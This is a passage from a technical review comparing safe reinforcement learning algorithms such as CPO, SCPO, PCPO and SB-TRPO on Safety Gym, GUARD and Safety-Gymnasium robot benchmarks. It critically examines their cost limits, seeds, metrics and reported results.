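Random layouts and small batches might have contributed to CPO's excess cost in Safety Gym, but they are not enough to produce it on their own. Random layouts might make costs vary more between episodes, and Safety Gym's batches for Point and Car held 30 episodes, compared with at least 770 for Point-Circle in the CPO paper. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, an average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 7. CPO then favours steps with low cost estimates in a noisy batch, and the true costs of such steps tend to be higher than predicted. However, the navigation tasks in Safety-Gymnasium also have random layouts, and *CSPO*'s batches held only 20 episodes, yet CPO ended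 within 2.5 of the limit on three of the four tasks and about 8 above it on the fourth, CarButton.

Ray and colleagues also left out CPO's cost shaping, but this is an even weaker explanation. CPO had followed the limit on Point-Gather without shaping, and *CSPO* also lists no shaping in its settings for CPO.

That leaves the implementation and its settings as the most likely cause of the large excess, at least for Point and Car. Ray and colleagues tuned each algorithm by hand and caution that their results do not show the best each can do. They used hidden layers of 256 units, while *CSPO* used 64. An implementation would also misjudge how large a step is needed to remove a violation if it mixed discounted and undiscounted costs. CPO's theory limits a discounted cost, which cannot exceed 100 at γ = 0.99, while Safety Gym limits an undiscounted total that can reach 1,000.

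*SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a rival toolkit for autonomous driving, describes the older code's modules as highly coupled, which would make such details hard to isolate. Running the 2019 code and OmniSafe's version on the same tasks would be a direct test. *CSPO*'s navigation tasks use only Point and Car, so its results do not show whether CPO would still fail with Doggo.

Milosevic and colleagues later found that, on average over eight tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian ended within the limit and CPO did not, which agrees with the Safety Gym results. But CPO had less regret than TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian on every task, which agrees with the CPO paper's claim about training.

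### Navigation and running favour different methods

In *CSPO*'s comparison, PID Lagrangian did well on running tasks and poorly on navigation tasks. Milosevic and colleagues found a similar split, although in their results PID Lagrangian had a slightly higher return than PPO-Lagrangian on one navigation task. CPO stayed well below the cost limit on Ant and Humanoid but exceeded it on most of the navigation tasks.

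C-TRPO's advantage also depends on the kind of task. On three of the four running tasks, its regret was 3 to 11 times lower than CPO's. On three of the four navigation tasks, their regret was within 4 per cent of each other. Averaged over all eight tasks, C-TRPO without its longer recovery phase still had less regret than CPO with one, but that average does not reflect how little C-TRPO gained on most of the navigation tasks.

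One likely reason for the split is that a safety margin reduces reward more on some tasks than on others. A running robot can avoid most of its cost by moving slightly slower. On the running task in the table above, P3O cut the final cost to 4.2, about a quarter of CPO's, and gave up only 1.4 per cent of the return. A robot that must cross a cluttered floor has to make detours or stay put, and on the navigation task P3O lost nearly all of its reward by keeping a margin. Milosevic and colleagues note that P3O gives up reward to achieve low regret, but their results for individual tasks show that it does so mainly on navigation.

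Results on Hopper, a one-legged running task, do not fully fit this split. *CSPO* reports a return of only 607 for PPO-Lagrangian and 1,579 for PID Lagrangian, both within the cost limit. CPO's return was 1,639, but its cost of 28.1 exceeded the limit.

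## Benchmark results with a cost limit of zero

An average cost limit of 25 per episode is an odd target when each unit of cost is a collision, because it allows an average of 25 collisions per episode. Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero when they compared SCPO with other methods, and Wagner and colleagues did the same for SB-TRPO. A policy meets this limit only if it never causes a violation, and no method met it on the harder tasks.

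### SCPO's 14 test suites

Zhao and colleagues added robots and obstacles to Safety Gym. Their results tables cover five robots: Point, a three-link Swimmer, a Drone with four propellers, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker. A three-jointed arm and a humanoid appear only in learning curves. Every robot has to reach a goal while avoiding one, four or eight obstacles of a single kind. In Point-Hazard-8, for example, the point robot has to avoid eight hazards.

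Hazards are circles on the floor, or spheres in the air for the drone, and the robot can pass through them. The cost of a step is the depth of intrusion into the nearest one:

C = max(0, R − l)

Here R is the hazard's radius and l is the robot's distance from its centre. A robot 0.2 from the centre of a hazard with radius 0.3 incurs a cost of 0.1. Pillars are solid, and each step in contact with one has a cost of 1.

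The eight baselines are plain TRPO, CPO, PCPO, TRPO-Lagrangian, a TRPO version of IPO, and three methods that act on single states or actions. Feasible Actor-Critic (FAC) learns a network that gives each state its own penalty multiplier. Safety Layer replaces the policy's action with the nearest one that a learned linear model predicts to be safe, and Unrolling Safety Layer corrects the action with gradient steps on a learned cost critic.

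Each method ran with two seeds, for 6 million steps on the simpler robots and 30 million on Ant and Walker. Each entry gives the final return, the final episode cost and the cost rate over training:

| Method | Point-Hazard-8 | Point-Pillar-8 | Drone-3DHazard-8 | Walker-Hazard-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2.576, 0.541, 0.0071 | 2.610, 3.481, 0.0212 | 2.421, 0.456, 0.0057 | 2.647, 0.327, 0.0096 |
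| CPO | 2.644, 0.294, 0.0041 | 2.644, 0.566, 0.0166 | 2.422, 0.694, 0.0041 | 2.621, 0.178, 0.0069 |
| PCPO | 2.625, 0.384, 0.0052 | 2.570, 6.625, 0.0219 | 2.184, 0.518, 0.0027 | 2.641, 0.201, 0.0074 |
| SCPO | 2.579, 0.143, 0.0020 | 2.416, 0.259, 0.0024 | 2.385, 0.048, 0.0012 | 2.575, 0.055, 0.0029 |

SCPO had the lowest cost rate in all 14 suites and the lowest episode cost in 12. Its episode cost was below CPO's in every suite and about a third of CPO's in the median suite.

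Zhao and colleagues describe SCPO's costs as near zero, which is more accurate for some suites than others. With one and four pillars, its episode cost was 0.004 and 0.006 respectively. Any episode with a collision costs at least 1, so at most 0.6 per cent of episodes had one. With eight pillars, collisions could have occurred in up to 26 per cent of episodes. On Point-Hazard-8, SCPO still incurred about a quarter of the cost of TRPO, which has no safety constraints.

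### Results that go against SCPO

On Point-Pillar-8, SCPO had the lowest return of the nine methods, 2.416 compared with 2.644 for CPO. If episodes where the robot never reaches the goal earn nothing, this gap would mean that SCPO's robot failed in about 9 per cent more episodes.

Safety Layer had a lower final episode cost than SCPO in two of the three drone suites. The difference was large with one hazard (0.004 against 0.042) but negligible with four (0.053 against 0.055). Safety Layer's cost rate was higher in both suites, but that measure includes the first third of training, when it ran as unconstrained TRPO to collect data for its cost model. It did very badly on some other robots. On Swimmer-Hazard-1 its episode cost was 10.0, nearly 19 times TRPO's. Zhao and colleagues attribute such failures to a linear model that is too simple for the robot's motion.

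The humanoid trained with SCPO had the lowest cost rate but a higher episode cost than several baselines, so it did more harm per trip to the goal than they did. Zhao and colleagues explain that it took more cautious routes around the hazards, which made its episodes longer. A low cost rate is therefore a weak sign of safety, because a robot can halve it by taking twice as long with the same total cost. SCPO's constraint also permits a high episode cost, since it limits only the peak cost.

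### Why the returns are nearly equal

Most methods earned a return between 2.37 and 2.65 in every suite, which Zhao and colleagues present as evidence that SCPO gains safety without sacrificing reward. The reward function makes this outcome almost automatic. On each step the robot earns the distance it has gained towards the goal, plus 1 when it arrives. Over an episode these distances add up to

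return = starting distance − final distance + 1

The main text of the SCPO paper says that the episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, but the appendix says that the goal moves and the episode continues. The returns fit the first description, because a robot that kept reaching new goals would earn far more than 2.6. If the episode ends at the goal, every robot that reaches it from the same starting point earns the same return, however long its route.

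A detour around a hazard therefore doesn't lower the reported return, although it does lower the discounted return used in training, where a discount factor of 0.99 favours early rewards. The tables can show whether a method stopped its robot from reaching the goal, as SCPO may sometimes have done on Point-Pillar-8, but not how much longer a safe robot takes to get there. Time to the goal would have been a more useful measure of the performance SCPO gives up.

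### Two seeds and uneven baselines

With two seeds per method and no error bars, no single row of these tables is reliable. Comparing IPO with TRPO gives a rough idea of the noise. IPO's barrier is undefined at a limit of zero for any policy that incurs a cost. In 8 of the 14 suites, IPO's return, episode cost and cost rate match TRPO's to four decimal places, so the barrier apparently had no effect there. In the other six, the two methods' episode costs differ by 5 to 34 per cent. If the barrier was inactive in those suites too, these differences are due to chance.

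SCPO's smallest advantage over CPO, 21 per cent on Swimmer-Hazard-4, falls within that range. In the other 13 suites, its episode cost was at least 40 per cent lower than CPO's. If the two methods were equally safe, SCPO would have the lower cost in all 14 suites only about once in 16,000 comparisons. This consistency is much stronger evidence than any one result, and it makes chance an unlikely explanation for the overall gap.

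Some baselines were also weak, so chance is not the only other possible explanation. The multiplier in TRPO-Lagrangian had a learning rate of 0.005. With an average cost of 0.5 and one plain gradient update per batch, it would rise by only 0.5 in 200 batches. On Point-Hazard-8, this baseline's episode cost was 0.512, barely below TRPO's 0.541. When Zhao and colleagues scaled up the penalty on that task, the cost fell significantly, but the robot learned to reach the goal much more slowly. They report that SCPO still converged faster, to a lower cost. This comparison tests TRPO-Lagrangian more fairly than the main tables do, but it covers only one task.

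PCPO's episode cost was higher than unconstrained TRPO's in six of the 14 suites, and CPO's was higher in three. FAC is the more demanding comparison for SCPO because it was also designed for state-wise safety. FAC had a lower episode cost than CPO in nine suites, and SCPO had a lower episode cost than FAC in all 14.

The tables also omit the expected peak cost, which SCPO limits. Zhao and colleagues plot it for SCPO on Ant and Walker, where it stays around zero, but they compare methods by total and average cost. Because peak and cumulative constraints allow the same policies at a limit of zero, only a comparison at a positive limit could test whether limiting peak cost is itself better than limiting cumulative cost.

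### GUARD: the same baselines on more tasks

GUARD, a benchmark from the Carnegie Mellon group that developed SCPO, tests SCPO's eight baselines more widely but does not test SCPO. Zhao and colleagues again used a cost limit of zero and two seeds. They report 45 experiments, 36 with eight hazards and nine with eight ghosts, hazards that move slowly towards the robot.

The tasks were to reach a goal, push a ball to a target, chase moving targets, and keep moving targets out of a protected area. Unlike the box in Safety Gym, the ball can roll away. The robots ranged from the point robot to an arm with six joints.

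CPO kept its return close to TRPO's on all four kinds of task but had difficulty staying safe when chasing targets. PCPO did worse on both return and safety, particularly in the chasing and defending tasks. Its projection did make the drone much safer than CPO did, though at some loss of reward. The SCPO tables show the same pattern for the drone with eight hazards, where PCPO's episode cost was 0.52 and CPO's was 0.69. But with one hazard, PCPO's was 3.2 and CPO's was 0.07, so the projection does not reliably make even the drone safer.

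In four selected suites, which used the point or the ant robot with either hazards or ghosts, Lagrangian-type methods were the safest group, followed by CPO and PCPO, with the two safety-layer methods last. Zhao and colleagues note that this agrees with the Safety Gym results, in which Lagrangian methods gave up reward for safety and CPO did the opposite. But in their overall summary of GUARD, they say the safety-layer methods reduced cost better than the other two groups. Both can be true only if the ranking depends heavily on the robot. Safety Layer did work well on the drone and the three-jointed arm and badly on the ant, while the Lagrangian-type methods had trouble earning reward with the arms.

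The SCPO tables do not support ranking Lagrangian methods above CPO in general either. In 9 of the 14 suites, CPO had a lower episode cost than TRPO-Lagrangian, though on Swimmer-Hazard-8 the difference was only 0.0004.

Replacing hazards with ghosts raised TRPO's cost for every robot. For the point robot, most constrained methods' costs fell relative to TRPO's, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as resilience to harder constraints. However, a method's cost can rise even as its ratio to TRPO's cost falls. For example, if TRPO's cost rises from 0.5 to 2 and another method's from 0.4 to 1, the ratio drops from 0.8 to 0.5.

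### What a zero limit does to CPO and PCPO

At a cost limit of zero, CPO's violation c equals the policy's entire cost return. Each update must remove all of that cost or, if the trust region is too small, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores reward. A policy with continuous controls rarely reaches a cost of exactly zero, so CPO is seldom free of this requirement for long.

With a cost limit of zero, PCPO's projection must remove all of the predicted cost in one step, even if that step goes far outside the trust region. Zhao and colleagues list no line search for PCPO in the SCPO experiments, so nothing shortened these steps. This may be why PCPO sometimes incurred more cost than TRPO.

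Wagner and colleagues tested both methods at a cost limit of zero on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds and 20 million steps per run. They used two measures designed for hard constraints. The safety probability is the share of episodes with no cost. The safe reward is the average return, counting the return as zero in any episode with a cost. For example, a robot that gets a return of 10 in every episode but incurs a cost in half of them has a safe reward of 5.

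They also ran CPO and C-TRPO, among others, with a limit of 15 on four of the tasks. Each entry gives the safe reward and then the safety probability:

| Method and limit | Car Circle | Point Push | Point Goal | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5, 99% | 0.33, 79% | 1.6, 68% | 48, 98% |
| CPO, limit 0 | 0.96, 99% | −1.2, 77% | −1.3, 86% | −3.8, 99% |
| CPO, limit 15 | 8.3, 54% | 0.24, 61% | 0.29, 69% | 0.001, 0.1% |
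| C-TRPO, limit 0 | 0.54, 97% | −1.4, 83% | −2.2, 88% | −18, 97% |
| C-TRPO, limit 15 | 11, 69% | 0.48, 58% | 1.2, 66% | 0.05, 0.9% |
| PCPO, limit 0 | 11, 89% | −1.1, 79% | −1.3, 81% | 5, 13% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, limit 0 | 11, 81% | −0.49, 78% | 0.09, 79% | 1.3, 33% |

With a cost limit of zero, CPO was usually safe because its robots did very little. In Wagner and colleagues' recordings, the car moved back and forth near the centre of the circle instead of driving round it, and in the Goal task it kept away from the area with the goals and hazards. The swimmer sometimes stayed in place or went backwards.

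Raising the limit to 15 increased CPO's safe reward on Car Circle from 0.96 to 8.3 and C-TRPO's from 0.54 to 11, so the zero limit was largely responsible for their poor returns there. Wagner and colleagues describe the reward gains on the easier tasks as insubstantial, which does not fit these figures. They are right that the higher limit reduced safety, as the share of safe episodes fell to 54 per cent for CPO and 69 per cent for C-TRPO. On Swimmer, almost every episode had a violation with a limit of 15.

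The Hopper running task is an exception. CPO kept every episode safe there and earned a safe reward of 880, about the same as SB-TRPO's 860. CPO probably did well because a robot that cannot yet run does not break a speed limit, so CPO starts with no cost to remove. C-TRPO earned only 4.2 because its barrier needs a positive margin, which a zero limit never provides.

CPO's results are very different in the SCPO comparison, where it earns full returns at the same limit. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, an episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, so it crosses the hazards once, and arriving sooner shortens its exposure to them. In Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task, a new goal appears after each success, so the robot keeps encountering hazards as it earns more reward. The hazard cost in Zhao and colleagues' tests also increases with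 the robot's depth inside the hazard, which lets the algorithm distinguish worse intrusions from milder ones, while each step inside a Safety-Gymnasium hazard has a cost of 1 regardless of depth.

### How safe SB-TRPO's robots were

SB-TRPO was the only method in the main comparison with a positive safe reward and at least 65 per cent safe episodes on all seven tasks. PCPO earned more on Car Circle (11 compared with 7.5), but 89 per cent of its episodes were safe, compared with 99 per cent for SB-TRPO. P3O also earned more than SB-TRPO on Swimmer (94 compared with 48), with 88 per cent of episodes safe compared with 98 per cent.

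Wagner and colleagues rank a method by safe reward only if at least half of its episodes are safe. This threshold is lenient, given that the constraints are meant to rule out any violation. At 75 per cent, SB-TRPO would no longer qualify on Point Goal, and TRPO-Lagrangian would lead with a safe reward of only 0.09.

Another weakness of safe reward is that it counts an unsafe episode as zero, which raises the score when the episode's return is negative. On Point Goal, for example, CPO's average return was −1.5, but its safe reward was −1.3.

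The safety probability also does not measure how bad an unsafe episode is. SB-TRPO's average cost on Point Goal was 18, and 68 per cent of its episodes had no cost, so the remaining 32 per cent averaged about 56. CPO's unsafe episodes were rarer but averaged about 66. Both figures are more than twice the usual limit of 25 on average cost per episode.

Part of SB-TRPO's lead also depends on giving the other methods a limit of zero. On Point Goal, C-TRPO with a limit of 15 earned a reward of 1.2 with 66 per cent of episodes safe, close to SB-TRPO's 1.6 and 68 per cent. Wagner and colleagues tried no other positive limit, so a value between 0 and 15 might have suited C-TRPO better. They object to tuning the limit because the amount of violation needed for learning varies widely between tasks, from about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on the circle and running tasks. SB-TRPO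 used the same safety bias, 0.75, on every task, which is a practical advantage even where a tuned limit would do about as well.

A zero limit also provides little information once a policy is nearly safe. On the navigation tasks, a robot that narrowly misses a hazard incurs the same cost as one that stays far away. On Car Circle, a car trained with SB-TRPO sometimes began violating the constraint again after its cost had been close to zero. Wagner and colleagues explain that the update ignores how close a safe policy is to an unsafe one.

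The comparison did not include SCPO. The group that designed SCPO ran the tests of it in both the SCPO and ASCPO papers, so the evidence for SCPO's lead over CPO still comes from that group's implementations and tasks.
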